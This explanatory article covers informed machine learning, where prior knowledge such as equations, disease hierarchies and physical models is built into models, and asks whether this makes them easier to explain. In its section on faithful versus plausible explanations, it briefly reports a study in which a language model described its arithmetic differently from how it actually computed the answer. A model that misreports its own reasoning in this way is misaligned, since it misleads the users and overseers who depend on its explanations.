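# Using prior knowledge to make machine learning models easier to explain: equations, logic rules and knowledge graphs

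## What informed machine learning is, and three ways it can serve explanation

In informed machine learning, a model learns from both training data and existing knowledge about the problem that can be stated formally. This knowledge may take the form of physical equations, logic rules or a knowledge graph, which is a network of entities and labelled relations between them, such as "aspirin treats pain". Engineers mostly use informed machine learning when data are scarce or when predictions must respect known laws. Some researchers also think it might make models easier to explain, because most current models are hard to understand and people can read the knowledge added to them. Beckh, Müller and colleagues surveyed attempts to do this in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), and revised the survey as *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning* (2023).

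A model that predicts deaths from pneumonia shows why explanations might need prior knowledge. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. They wanted to tell high-risk patients, whom a hospital should admit, from low-risk ones, who are better off at home. The model adds up separate scores for 46 features, such as age, heart rate and chest X-ray findings, and for ten pairs of features. Anyone can therefore look up how much a feature raised or lowered a patient's predicted risk. For example, being over 85 raised it and having asthma lowered it.

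The asthma score correctly describes the model and reflects a real pattern, since the asthmatics in the records did die less often. But it doesn't show why. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. None of the 46 features records this. Someone who had only the score might conclude that asthmatics can safely stay at home, when without hospital treatment their risk is much higher than other people's.

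### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Caruana and colleagues could find the asthma score because their model is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its workings directly. A small decision tree is also interpretable. Beckh and colleagues point out that models become less interpretable as they grow, because nobody can follow a tree with thousands of branches. Even a very simple model is hard to understand if people can't tell what its input features mean.

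Neural networks, even small ones, are too complex to read in this way. This mattered in a mid-1990s research project that tried several methods on pneumonia records. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The team still decided not to try the networks on patients. A less accurate method that produces readable rules had produced the rule "asthma lowers risk", so the networks had surely learned it too. The team knew several ways to fix that fault, but they worried about faults they could not see, such as a similar pattern for pregnant women.

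For models like these, people resort to post-hoc explanations: accounts of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces. Three types are common.

Attribution methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the pixels. Several of these methods use the Shapley value from game theory, which treats the features as players who produce the prediction together. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. SHAP is the best-known method of this kind. A review of heart damage from cancer drugs, *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, warns that a feature with a high SHAP value influences the model's prediction but may not cause the illness.

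A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, including its mistakes, so that people can read the simple model instead. For example, one could fit a small decision tree to a neural network's outputs. LIME, a popular method, imitates the model only around a single prediction. It varies the input slightly, collects the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. If only a huge tree can imitate the network, the tree is no easier to read than the network.

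A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Beckh and colleagues imagine a customer who asks why the bank refused them a loan when their neighbour got one. A useful answer gives the deciding difference, for example that the model would have approved the application if the customer's income had been £3,000 higher. The hard part is finding changes that are both small and realistic.

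### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can fail in two separate ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. The asthma score is faithful, since it is one of the numbers the model adds up, but it is not plausible, because a doctor would find it absurd.

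The reverse case is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component that writes out reasons for the model's decisions, trained on explanations that people wrote. The component learns to produce convincing text, but nothing makes that text match the model's computation. A real example comes from the AI company Anthropic, which traced some of the computations inside its language model Claude in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). According to TechSpot, Claude added 36 and 59 without the school method of adding the ones and carrying the ten, but left out its actual method when a user asked how it had reached the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that this happens because the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over accurate ones. Such an explanation may be worse than none if a judge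 is relying on a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend.

Asking users, or checking whether explanations help them make better decisions, does not establish whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a heatmap highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the model more when the heatmap looks sensible, so their decisions will improve, even though every heatmap is false. User performance shows whether an explanation is useful, which is still worth knowing.

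So researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They may erase the words that an attribution method ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. They may also compare the explanations for two nearly identical inputs that get the same prediction, or train a second model to make the same predictions as the first and check whether the method explains both models alike. Each test depends on an assumption that can be wrong. Erasing words works only if the parts of an input contribute independently, and comparing two models works only if models that make the same predictions also reason the same way. The tests are also better at disproving faithfulness than at establishing it. Any explanation simpler than the model will differ from it somewhere, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input. A thesis from November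 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as an open problem, with tests that rest on different assumptions and give conclusions that vary by task and model.

Jacovi and Goldberg hold supposedly interpretable models to the same standard. Many researchers treated a network's attention weights, which govern how strongly it draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on this. The same warning applies to a model with readable knowledge built into it, because the model may not make much use of that knowledge.

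### Knowledge as a second source

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) proposed a common term and a definition for work that combines knowledge with data, which had gone by many names, including physics-guided neural networks and semantic-based regularisation. It defines informed machine learning as learning from a hybrid source of data and prior knowledge. The prior knowledge must come from an independent source, have a formal representation, and enter the learning pipeline explicitly. Knowledge here means validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts. The validation can come from a scientific experiment or from the shared experience of people in a trade.

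All machine learning draws on human knowledge. People label the data and do feature engineering, which means constructing inputs that they expect to be useful. For example, one column in the pneumonia data gives the number of diseases each patient has. Somebody used medical judgement to create that column, but nobody can now separate that judgement from the data. In an informed version of the pneumonia model, someone would write down "asthma does not lower the risk of death" as a separate constraint, and training would have to take account of it alongside the records.

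The boundary is not always this clear. Von Rueden and colleagues exclude ordinary active learning, in which an algorithm asks a person to label selected examples, because the person contributes only labels. An earlier version of their survey also excludes models that learn only from simulated data, since these have a single source of information. But von Rueden and colleagues include convolutional networks, whose design assumes that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in a picture, and a very large share of ordinary image classifiers therefore qualifies. Beckh and colleagues describe the choice of hyperparameters (settings that developers fix before training) first as a typical implicit use of knowledge in traditional machine learning, and then as a way to bring knowledge into informed machine learning. A rough practical test is whether someone could supply the knowledge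 as a separate document and replace it with another without changing the data.

Von Rueden and colleagues built a taxonomy based on where the knowledge comes from, how it is represented, and where it enters the model. The source may be scientific knowledge, including engineering; world knowledge, which covers the rules of language and everyday facts, such as that birds have feathers; or expert knowledge, which is often informal, such as the know-how of physicians. They found eight forms of representation.

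| Representation | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equations | Equalities or inequalities between quantities | Water deeper in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it: ρ(d₁) ≤ ρ(d₂) for depths d₁ < d₂ |
| Differential equations | How a quantity changes in time or space | The heat equation, ∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x² |
| Simulation results | The numerical output of a computer simulation | Pictures of simulated traffic scenes |
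| Spatial invariances | What stays the same under shifts or rotations | A rotated object is still the same object |
| Logic rules | If–then statements | If an animal flies and lays eggs, it is a bird |
| Knowledge graphs | Labelled relations between entities | "Man wears shirt" |
| Probabilistic relations | Which variables depend on each other, and how | A driver's age is related to their aversion to risk |
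| Human feedback | Judgements that people give through an interface | A user drags similar data points closer together |

A formal statement can still be wrong. The table's bird rule, which comes from the earlier version of the survey, would classify wasps as birds.

The knowledge then enters at one of four stages of the learning pipeline. One of the survey's recurring examples, a model of lake temperatures by Karpatne and colleagues (2017), uses physics at three of them. In the training data, a physical simulation of the lake provides an estimated temperature as an extra input, so the model mainly has to learn where the simulation is wrong. The learning algorithm fits the model by minimising a loss, a number that measures its errors, and Karpatne and colleagues add a term to the loss that grows whenever the predictions place denser water above lighter water. At the last stage, the final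 hypothesis, developers can count how often the trained model's predictions break this density rule, and use the count to compare it with other models or to flag suspicious outputs.

The remaining stage is the hypothesis set, the set of functions that the model could in principle learn. The model's architecture and settings determine this set before any fitting. Developers add knowledge at this stage by shaping the architecture, for example by assigning particular neurons to the symbols in a logic rule.

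Researchers were combining prior knowledge with data before the term "informed machine learning" existed. Weather forecasters have combined physical models with observations since the 1950s. Until the 1980s, most AI research used explicit symbols and rules, and researchers were already studying how expert systems, which reason from rules supplied by specialists, could explain their conclusions. In the 1990s, Towell and Shavlik turned sets of rules into the starting structure of neural networks, which they called knowledge-based artificial neural networks. In the 2000s, researchers worked out how to add prior knowledge to support vector machines, then the standard tool for classification.

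The taxonomy is still in use. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026), which compares three ways to model a power system, describes its methods by source, representation and stage. Terminology still varies somewhat, though. A 2025 systematic review of related methods, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, uses "injection" for putting knowledge into a model and "extraction" for getting it out.

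### Three routes from knowledge to explanation

Von Rueden and colleagues sorted the literature by purpose and called interpretability a minor goal. Researchers mostly wanted better performance, and also wanted to train with less data or keep predictions consistent with what they knew. Beckh and colleagues, who included von Rueden, say that this taxonomy treats interpretability as a side effect, and they make it the focus of their own survey.

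Beckh and colleagues argue that an explanation always answers a question, and that the question arises in a context. A doctor who receives a sepsis warning needs a different explanation than the patient does. Attribution methods don't account for the question or its context. They show that a feature and a prediction go together, and leave the user to work out why. A layperson may not know enough to do so, and some features, such as the raw samples of an audio signal, mean little to anyone. An explanation based only on the data also can't draw on anything outside it. Beckh and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge should supply the missing context.

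Interviews with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* give this some support. Most participants liked the SHAP plots the researchers showed them. But one clinician did not know what a SHAP value was, and another participant said, "It would be complete for me if normal ranges were included". Normal ranges are prior knowledge in Beckh and colleagues' sense. A third participant approved of a plot because it ranked a familiar blood marker first, as expected. That participant was judging whether the plot was plausible, which is not evidence that it was faithful. The interviews show that users notice missing context, but not whether adding it would improve anyone's understanding of the model.

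Prior knowledge supplies context only if someone has recorded the relevant fact, as the pneumonia case shows. A medical knowledge base that listed asthma as a danger to pneumonia patients would have flagged the negative score as suspect. It could not have explained the score, because the explanation was a fact about hospital admissions rather than lung disease.

Beckh and colleagues divide the existing work by where the knowledge goes and how people obtain it. In one group of methods, the knowledge enters the learning pipeline at any of the four stages and acts as a readable part of the model. For example, Wang and colleagues combined users' viewing records and a film database in one knowledge graph. Their system recommends a film by scoring the paths from the user to that film, such as one through a director whose other films the user has watched. The path also serves as the reason for the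 recommendation.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) raises an objection to this route: engineers who study models to learn about a design may find out nothing new if they build in what they already know. The survey cautiously concludes that they can still learn something, since a model with built-in knowledge may confirm, adjust or add to that knowledge. The objection still matters for discovery, because an engineer who requires a curve to rise learns nothing when the explanation shows that it rises. It matters much less to an auditor, who mainly wants to check that the model agrees with what is already known.

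Another route puts the knowledge into the explanation method and leaves the trained model unchanged, so it works on models already in service. A method that looks for counterfactuals might produce one that requires the loan applicant to be ten years younger. If the user first specifies which features can change and within what range, the method can search only among changes the applicant could make. Von Rueden and colleagues' taxonomy had no place for this route because its last stage is the trained model, so Beckh and colleagues added the explanation method as another place where knowledge can enter. They see great potential in this route for adapting explanations to different users.

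It also carries the greatest risk of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because the added knowledge changes what the user reads without changing the model's computation. Beckh and colleagues note that post-hoc explanations are already approximations, and they fear that added knowledge worsens the problem if it only makes the model look more sensible. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer models that are interpretable from the start.

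The remaining approach is to use explanations to correct the model. In a well-known case, heatmaps revealed that an image classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark that appeared on most of the horse pictures. A person who notices this can mark the watermark as irrelevant and retrain the model. "Prior" is a slightly odd term for this knowledge. Everyone already knew that a watermark has no bearing on whether an animal is a horse, but nobody had a reason to write it down until an explanation exposed the error. Caruana and colleagues proposed a similar repair for the pneumonia model, in which an expert deletes the asthma score or redraws it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They could rely on their explanation because the score was itself part of the model. A post-hoc heatmap may misrepresent how the model works, which could lead the expert to correct a nonexistent fault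 and miss a real one.

Beckh and colleagues included only papers that claimed to improve explainability under these headings, so their sample is selective. Many of the papers did not measure whether explainability had improved.

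## Choosing the knowledge, its form and where it enters

A model that predicts hospital readmission, included in Beckh and colleagues' survey, illustrates the choices a team faces before using prior knowledge. More than 17% of patients on Medicare, a US federal insurance programme, return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. In *Tree-based Regularization for Interpretable Readmission Prediction*, Jiang, Chandola and Hewner (2019) predicted these returns from patients' past diagnoses. Hospitals and insurers record each diagnosis as a code, and the data contained thousands of codes. A logistic regression gives each code its own weight, and nobody can take in thousands of weights. Jiang and colleagues hoped that an existing classification of diseases would make the model readable.

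### Who needs the explanation, and what must it answer?

A team should decide who will read the explanation before looking for prior knowledge, because readers need different things. Beckh and colleagues give the example of an auditor, who has to judge a system without being an expert on the technology. An auditor can check the model against a statement of what it should do, such as a list of known risk factors. A scientist who hopes to learn something from the model should not build in whatever it is meant to reveal.

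Jiang and colleagues intended their model for the staff who plan a patient's discharge. They describe a 55-year-old man whose potassium rose too high during a hospital stay for a kidney stone. He recovered and went to a nursing facility, where he stopped eating and drinking. A week later his heart stopped because of another potassium imbalance, and he died in intensive care. They argue that their model would have listed electrolyte imbalance as a risk factor, and that the staff could then have asked the facility to monitor it.

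The heading "Disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance" is therefore more useful for deciding what to watch after the patient leaves than any one of the specific codes under it. Jiang and colleagues present this as a real case, but they describe only what the model would have reported. The man's doctors had also found the imbalance during his first stay, so they had little need for a model to identify it.

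### What knowledge exists, and how far to trust it

Useful knowledge may already be written down, and it can come from work on a different problem. Jiang and colleagues used ICD-9-CM, the American version of an international disease classification, which arranges 14,567 codes in a five-level tree. The tree runs from 19 broad groups, such as diseases of the circulatory system, down to individual conditions.

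Knowledge that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the ICD tree is mainly for insurance billing, and von Rueden and colleagues describe its content as a mix of natural science and social considerations. The tree reliably shows which group a code belongs to, but it does not establish that codes in the same group have similar effects on readmission, which the readmission model also requires.

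There is some evidence that the assumption helps. Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, added the newer ICD-10 tree to two neural networks that predict readmissions and emergency admissions. They tried different combinations of the tree's levels, and the network predicted significantly better than without the tree in 26 of 28 comparisons. The most useful level varied with the task and the network. They also checked how neatly related codes clustered inside the networks, but not whether people found the networks easier to understand.

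Knowledge is often incomplete. For cases where an equation captures the main process but misses details, Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024), in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*, describe a "delta model":

H(x) = P(x) + D(x)

Here P is the known equation and D is a correction learned from data. The researchers tested this approach on artificial motion-sensor readings with one stretch missing. The equation alone missed short-term effects, and the learned model alone had no data to work from in the gap. The sum of the two did well throughout, but the test was easy because the researchers had used the same equation to generate the data. This approach helps with explanation because people can inspect the two parts separately, and a large correction means that the equation explains little.

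When experts disagree, expressing their knowledge as a probability is safer than expressing it as a rule. Von Rueden and colleagues mention methods that combine several experts' opinions into a prior distribution, which states how likely each possible value is before the model sees any data. If wide disagreement produces a wide prior, the data can easily override it. Errors are harder to deal with, because a mistake built into the model will look like established fact in the explanation. Training the model with and without the knowledge at least shows where the two versions differ.

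### Asking a language model

Interviewing experts takes time and money, so some researchers ask large language models instead. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) gives a language model a description of the problem and the statistical model, then asks for several sets of priors, each with a justification and a confidence score. For readmission, a language model might suggest how much heart failure raises the odds and how uncertain that figure is.

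Language models' stated uncertainty is unreliable. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) cites a test by Hobor and colleagues in which 95% intervals from eleven language models contained the true value only 9–44% of the time. It also cites Renda and colleagues, who found that the confidence of six leading models was only weakly related to their accuracy. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), language models estimating population statistics clearly beat a naive baseline on familiar topics but struggled with specialised health data, the kind a readmission model needs. Web search helped some models slightly but made already accurate models worse.

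One remedy in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* is to keep the language model's central estimate and use the data to recalibrate the spread. The model's training data may also have included the dataset or papers about it, in which case its answer would not be independent of the data. Nobody has validated the answer either, so it does not yet count as prior knowledge. A team can treat it as a draft and check it against published evidence.

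### How to write the knowledge down

Knowledge is easier to build into a model the more formally people have stated it. Some forms can be converted into others, so a team can often choose the form based on what it wants people to see. For example, software can turn a set of rules into a knowledge graph and back, and solving a differential equation numerically produces simulation results. This table shows the places of entry that are common in von Rueden and colleagues' survey.

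| Representation | Usual place of entry | What it lets a reader see | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equations | Learning algorithm | How often predictions break a stated relation | Someone must decide how much the equation counts against the data |
| Differential equations | Learning algorithm or hypothesis set | Which behaviour follows from a known law | Solutions may not be robust |
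| Simulation results | Training data | Where reality departs from the simulation | Simulated data differ from real data |
| Spatial invariances | Hypothesis set | Which changes to the input cannot affect the output | They reveal little about why the model made a prediction |
| Logic rules | Hypothesis set or learning algorithm | Which rule applies, and whether the prediction obeys it | Someone must write the rules, and many have exceptions |
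| Knowledge graphs | Hypothesis set | The path or category that links an input to a prediction | Results depend heavily on the choice of graph |
| Probabilistic relations | Learning algorithm or hypothesis set | How far the data moved an expert's starting belief | Beliefs are hard to put into numbers, and computation is costly |
| Human feedback | Learning algorithm | Which of the model's reasons people have rejected | It is slow, expensive and often informal |

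Researchers who aim at explanation use these forms unevenly. In Beckh and colleagues' 2023 table, 17 papers use human feedback and 13 use knowledge graphs. Six use algebraic equations, two use logic rules and two use probabilistic relations, with a few papers counted more than once. None uses differential equations or simulation results. Beckh and colleagues suspect that graphs and feedback dominate because people understand them easily, but warn that selection bias could also explain the pattern. The shortage of logic rules surprised them, though they note that many systems that combine logic with neural networks fall outside their definition because the designers plan both parts together instead of adding knowledge to an existing model.

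The missing forms of knowledge are common elsewhere. The earlier version of von Rueden and colleagues' survey lists 16 works that use simulation results and 11 that use differential equations. Beckh and colleagues could not find work that used these forms and also claimed to improve explanations.

Researchers have since filled part of this gap. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* reviews many ways to explain models that imitate simulators. These models typically learn from simulated data alone, so they are not strictly informed machine learning. Rudolph and colleagues describe models that contain differential equations as more interpretable, but their sensor example compares only predictions. The 2025 systematic review of symbolic injection and extraction now covers logic rules.

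### Which route to take

Most of the papers that Beckh and colleagues found on building knowledge into the learning pipeline add it to the learning algorithm, usually as an extra term in the loss. Beckh and colleagues think this approach is common because developers can keep their existing architecture and do less work. The disadvantage is that the extra term discourages the model from contradicting the knowledge but doesn't prevent it.

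Building the knowledge into the architecture gives a stronger guarantee. If a neuron receives inputs only from the codes for heart disease, it cannot respond to a broken leg. But someone has to design the network around the knowledge and redesign it when the knowledge changes. The network also can never learn a connection that the design leaves out.

A hospital that cannot retrain a model it has bought can still put the knowledge into the explanation method. For a readmission model, it could add up the contributions of all the codes in each ICD group and show staff the totals. In a logistic regression these totals would be exact, and the predictions would stay as accurate as before. But the model would still rely on scattered codes, and a total near zero could result from two codes with large opposite effects. Jiang and colleagues instead built the ICD tree into training, and compared their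 model only with models trained in other ways.

Correcting a model through its explanations suits a team that does not yet know what is wrong with the model. The team needs a working model and people with time to inspect it.

### Soft or hard constraints

A team that builds knowledge into training must also decide how strictly to enforce it. A soft constraint penalises violations during training, while a hard constraint makes them impossible, for example by moving each prediction to a nearby value that satisfies a known equation.

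*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) compares hard and soft constraints on a model of distillation, an industrial process for separating liquids. An unconstrained network fitted the data almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, but violated the known equations by about 0.24. The hard-constrained network reduced the violation to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but its mean squared error was 0.11. With a soft constraint, a heavier penalty reduced the violations but worsened the fit. A flexible enough network could have fitted the data and satisfied the equations if the data had obeyed them, so either the data didn't obey them or the hard-constrained network was difficult to train.

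Soft constraints also need tuning. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) tried 30 penalty settings and kept the one with the fewest violations, but these were still orders of magnitude larger than those of a hard-constrained network. Some methods called hard can also violate constraints. In *CAffNet* (2026), an earlier hard-constraint method and a network with soft constraints both broke some constraints when there were more constraints than outputs.

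With a hard constraint, a team can tell an auditor that the model cannot break a rule, provided the method's conditions hold. With a soft one, the team can only report how often the model broke the rule in tests. Hard constraints suit laws that the team would believe over any measurement, such as the conservation of mass, while soft constraints suit tendencies with exceptions. The assumption that related diseases have similar effects on readmission is a tendency, since a chronic illness and a sudden worsening of it can be neighbours in the ICD tree yet affect readmission differently.

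### What the disease tree did for the readmission model

Jiang and colleagues accordingly chose a soft constraint, a penalty added to the loss that was meant to gather the codes the model uses into a few branches of the tree. But for each pair of codes, the printed formula multiplies the squared difference between their weights by the distance between them in the tree, so it pushes hardest to equalise the weights of codes from different groups. Beckh and colleagues describe the penalty as discouraging bias toward one part of the tree, which fits the formula better than the stated aim does. The final model did concentrate on a few branches, so the software may have differed from the printed formula. Anyone who reuses the method would do better to give more weight to pairs that are close together.

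The model built with the tree used only 87 codes, several of which fell under headings that staff would recognise, including electrolyte disorders and heart failure. With an ordinary penalty that favours short lists, the model had included one rare form of tuberculosis and left out 35 related codes, for no obvious reason.

The gain in readability came with a large loss of accuracy. On intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, the AUC fell from 0.88 with the ordinary penalty to 0.71 with the tree. On insurance claims from New York, it fell from 0.68 to 0.62. Jiang and colleagues call the accuracy "comparable", which is hard to accept for the Boston data. An older tree-based penalty did better on both datasets, and its AUC of 0.70 on the New York claims was the highest. *Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2018) also reports that a tree-based penalty predicted better than other penalties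 that favour short lists. Adding the tree does not always reduce accuracy, so a team should try more than one way of adding it.

The evidence for better interpretability is a score that Jiang and colleagues invented. The score improves when the model uses either all or none of the codes under a heading, which is close to what they designed the penalty to achieve. A model that used no codes would get a perfect score. The researchers did not test whether discharge staff understood the model better.

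The shorter list makes it easy to see that several codes are for premature babies, even though Jiang and colleagues write that they selected patients aged 18 to 65. Either the selection went wrong or the description is inaccurate, and someone should find out which before using the model.

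## Building equations into a model

Jiang and colleagues brought the disease tree into their readmission model through an extra term in the loss. Equations usually enter a model in the same way. In the general form that von Rueden and colleagues give, training looks for the model f* that minimises a sum of three terms:

f* = argmin_f [ λₗ Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λᵣ R(f) + λₖ Lₖ(f(xᵢ), xᵢ) ]

Here f is a candidate model, xᵢ is the input for example i, and yᵢ is the measured answer, or label. The label loss L measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The regulariser R grows as the model becomes more complicated, for example as its weights get larger, so including it makes the model less likely to fit noise. The knowledge-based loss Lₖ measures how badly the predictions violate a known equation. The three λs set how much each term counts.

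The knowledge-based loss does not contain yᵢ, so a team can calculate it for inputs without labels, such as days when nobody measured the lake.

Karpatne and colleagues' lake model uses the rule that water density must not fall with depth. The model predicts temperatures, and a standard formula converts them to densities. Suppose the predictions imply a density of 999.2 kg per cubic metre at one depth and 999.0 at a greater depth. The penalty is the size of the violation:

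max(0, 999.2 − 999.0) = 0.2

If λₖ is 10, this adds 2 to the total loss, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that loss. If the two densities were swapped, the difference would be negative and the penalty would be zero. The rule excludes some wrong answers, but a model that predicted the same density at every depth would also have zero penalty, so the model still needs labels to find the right answer.

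### Equations that describe change

Many physical laws describe how a quantity changes. A cup of coffee, for example, cools faster when it is much hotter than the room:

dT/dt = −k(T − T_room)

Suppose k is 0.1 per minute, the room is at 20°C, and a neural network predicts that the coffee will be at 60°C after five minutes. The law requires the temperature to be falling by 4°C per minute at that moment. If the network's predicted curve is falling by only 3°C per minute, the difference, 1°C per minute, is called the residual. Training adds the average of the squared residuals at many chosen moments to the loss.

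Software finds the slope of the network's curve by automatic differentiation. A network is a chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and each operation has a known derivative. The software combines these derivatives using the chain rule, which gives the slope itself rather than an estimate from nearby points.

Researchers call a network trained this way a physics-informed neural network. As *Physics-Informed Deep Learning in Oncology* (2026) explains, the loss also penalises errors in the initial conditions, such as the coffee's starting temperature, and in the boundary conditions, which describe what happens at the edges of a region. If measurements exist, another term compares the predictions with them. Because the equation applies everywhere, the network can in principle make predictions well outside its data, but *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI in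 physics, warns that such predictions always need checking.

The equation and the data may also disagree. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026) examined this with Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, on a problem with a known exact solution. When the data did not fit the equation, the network's accuracy could not improve beyond a certain limit, which the paper calls a consistency barrier. A large residual after training therefore does not, alone, show whether the law is incomplete, the measurements are poor or training went badly.

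### Obeying a law does not make a network readable

Training a lake model with the density penalty makes its predictions more consistent with physics, but it does not show how the network arrives at them. The network has as many weights as one trained without the penalty, and they are just as hard to interpret.

*Discovering Scaling Exponents with Physics-Informed Müntz-Szász Networks* (2026) gives the example of some physical equations whose solutions follow a power law near a sharp corner, u ≈ c·r^α·sin(αθ), where r is the distance from the corner and θ is the angle around it. Scientists want to know the exponent α because theory predicts its value. A physics-informed network can learn the solution accurately, with a residual close to zero, without α appearing anywhere in the network. Scientists then have to fit the formula to the network's outputs to find α, which introduces further errors.

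Some researchers now look for physical concepts inside these networks. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) presents software that links concepts such as mass or damping to particular layers and then intervenes on those layers. Such a tool is needed because training a network on an equation isn't enough to make it interpretable.

### Hybrid models with named parts

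A hybrid model makes the physics part of the computation. Hydrologists have studied this approach closely, because they already have simple physical models of how rain becomes river flow. These models represent a catchment, the land that drains into a river, as a set of stores joined by flows. The simplest has one store:

change in S = P − E − Q, with Q = S/k

S is the water in the store, P is rainfall, E is evaporation and Q is the flow into the river. The parameter k, measured in days, describes how slowly the store drains. In an ordinary physical model, hydrologists fit a single constant value of k for each catchment.

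In the hybrid version, a neural network sets a new k every day. The network is usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries information forward from one day to the next. Its inputs are the recent weather and a description of the catchment, and its outputs are the parameters of the physical model, which then calculates the flow. Letting the parameters vary makes sense because soil, for example, conducts water less easily when it is dry. The approach is attractive for explanation because every store and flow has a name and a unit.

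But a parameter that can change daily can also remove the constraint that the physics places on the model. Suppose the store holds 100 mm of water and k is 20, so the outflow is 100/20 = 5 mm. After 3 mm of rain and no evaporation, the store holds 98 mm, and the same k would give an outflow of 4.9 mm the next day. If the river actually carried 14 mm that day, the LSTM can match it by setting k to 7, since 98/7 = 14. The flow has then nearly tripled even though the store has shrunk slightly.

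The model obeys Q = S/k on both days and loses no water. However, the equation no longer restricts the flow on any particular day, because the LSTM can produce almost any flow by adjusting k. Conservation of water still limits the total flow over time, but k now encodes the LSTM's own flow prediction rather than describing how the catchment drains.

### Right and wrong physics on British rivers

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained their models on British river records from 1980–1997 and tested them on 669 catchments for the years 1998–2008. They attached an LSTM to each of three physical models:

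- SHM, the Simple Hydrological Model, is a conventional design with eight parameters and separate stores for snow, soil water and three speeds of flow to the river.
- Bucket has a single store and leaves out most of what hydrologists know. Its k could range from 1 to 500.
- Nonsense is deliberately wrong. Rain goes first into the slow groundwater store and then moves up through the soil before it reaches the river.

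Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, retrained these models on 671 catchments and measured how much the models relied on the LSTM. The flow scores and entropies in this table come from that study, and the soil moisture figures come from the 2024 study. The flow score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, for which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. All figures are medians across catchments.

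| Physical part | Flow score without LSTM | Flow score with LSTM | Entropy of LSTM (nats) | Soil moisture correlation with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.865 | −151.2 | 0.90 (needs extra training) |
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 | −113.1 | 0.86 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 | −111.0 | 0.82 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 | −128.2 | 0.85 |

No hybrid predicted river flow better than the LSTM alone. The Bucket hybrid, which contains almost no hydrology, beat the SHM hybrid, and the Nonsense hybrid beat the conventional model without an LSTM. A good flow score is therefore no evidence that a hybrid's physics is right. The wrong physics did have some effect, since the Nonsense hybrid scored 0.06 below the LSTM alone.

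### Measuring how hard the network works

A perfect physical model would need only constant parameters, so an LSTM attached to it would have little to do. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the LSTM's activity through its hidden states, the 64 numbers that it updates each day. They calculated the entropy of these numbers:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of the hidden states over the test period. Entropy rises as the states spread out, and it can be negative for continuous quantities. The benchmark is the LSTM without any physics. If a hybrid has lower entropy than the benchmark, the physics has presumably made the task easier.

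The researchers first tried the measure on artificial rivers whose flow they generated from a known equation, Q = S^1.2/24. Every hybrid matched the flow almost perfectly. When the physical part had the correct form, the LSTM kept the parameters almost constant and recovered their true values. When the physical part wrongly used Q = S/k, the LSTM raised k at low flow and lowered it at high flow. When the physical part had an unnecessary parameter, the LSTM set it to zero. The entropy was lowest for the correct equation and higher than the benchmark for the wrong ones.

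On the real rivers, the LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of catchments, while the SHM hybrid had the lowest in 8 of 671. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that adding the physics usually made prediction harder, and that the hybrids did well because the LSTM compensated for it.

The entropy figures are weaker evidence than this suggests. If an LSTM's hidden states were half as large and the weights applied to them were twice as large, it could make almost the same predictions, but its entropy would be about 44 nats lower (64 × ln 2). That is more than the gap between any two models in the table. The LSTMs had the same size and similar training, but they fed into different physical models, so their hidden states may differ in scale. The comparison is also clearest when models predict equally well, as they did on the artificial rivers but not across the real ones.

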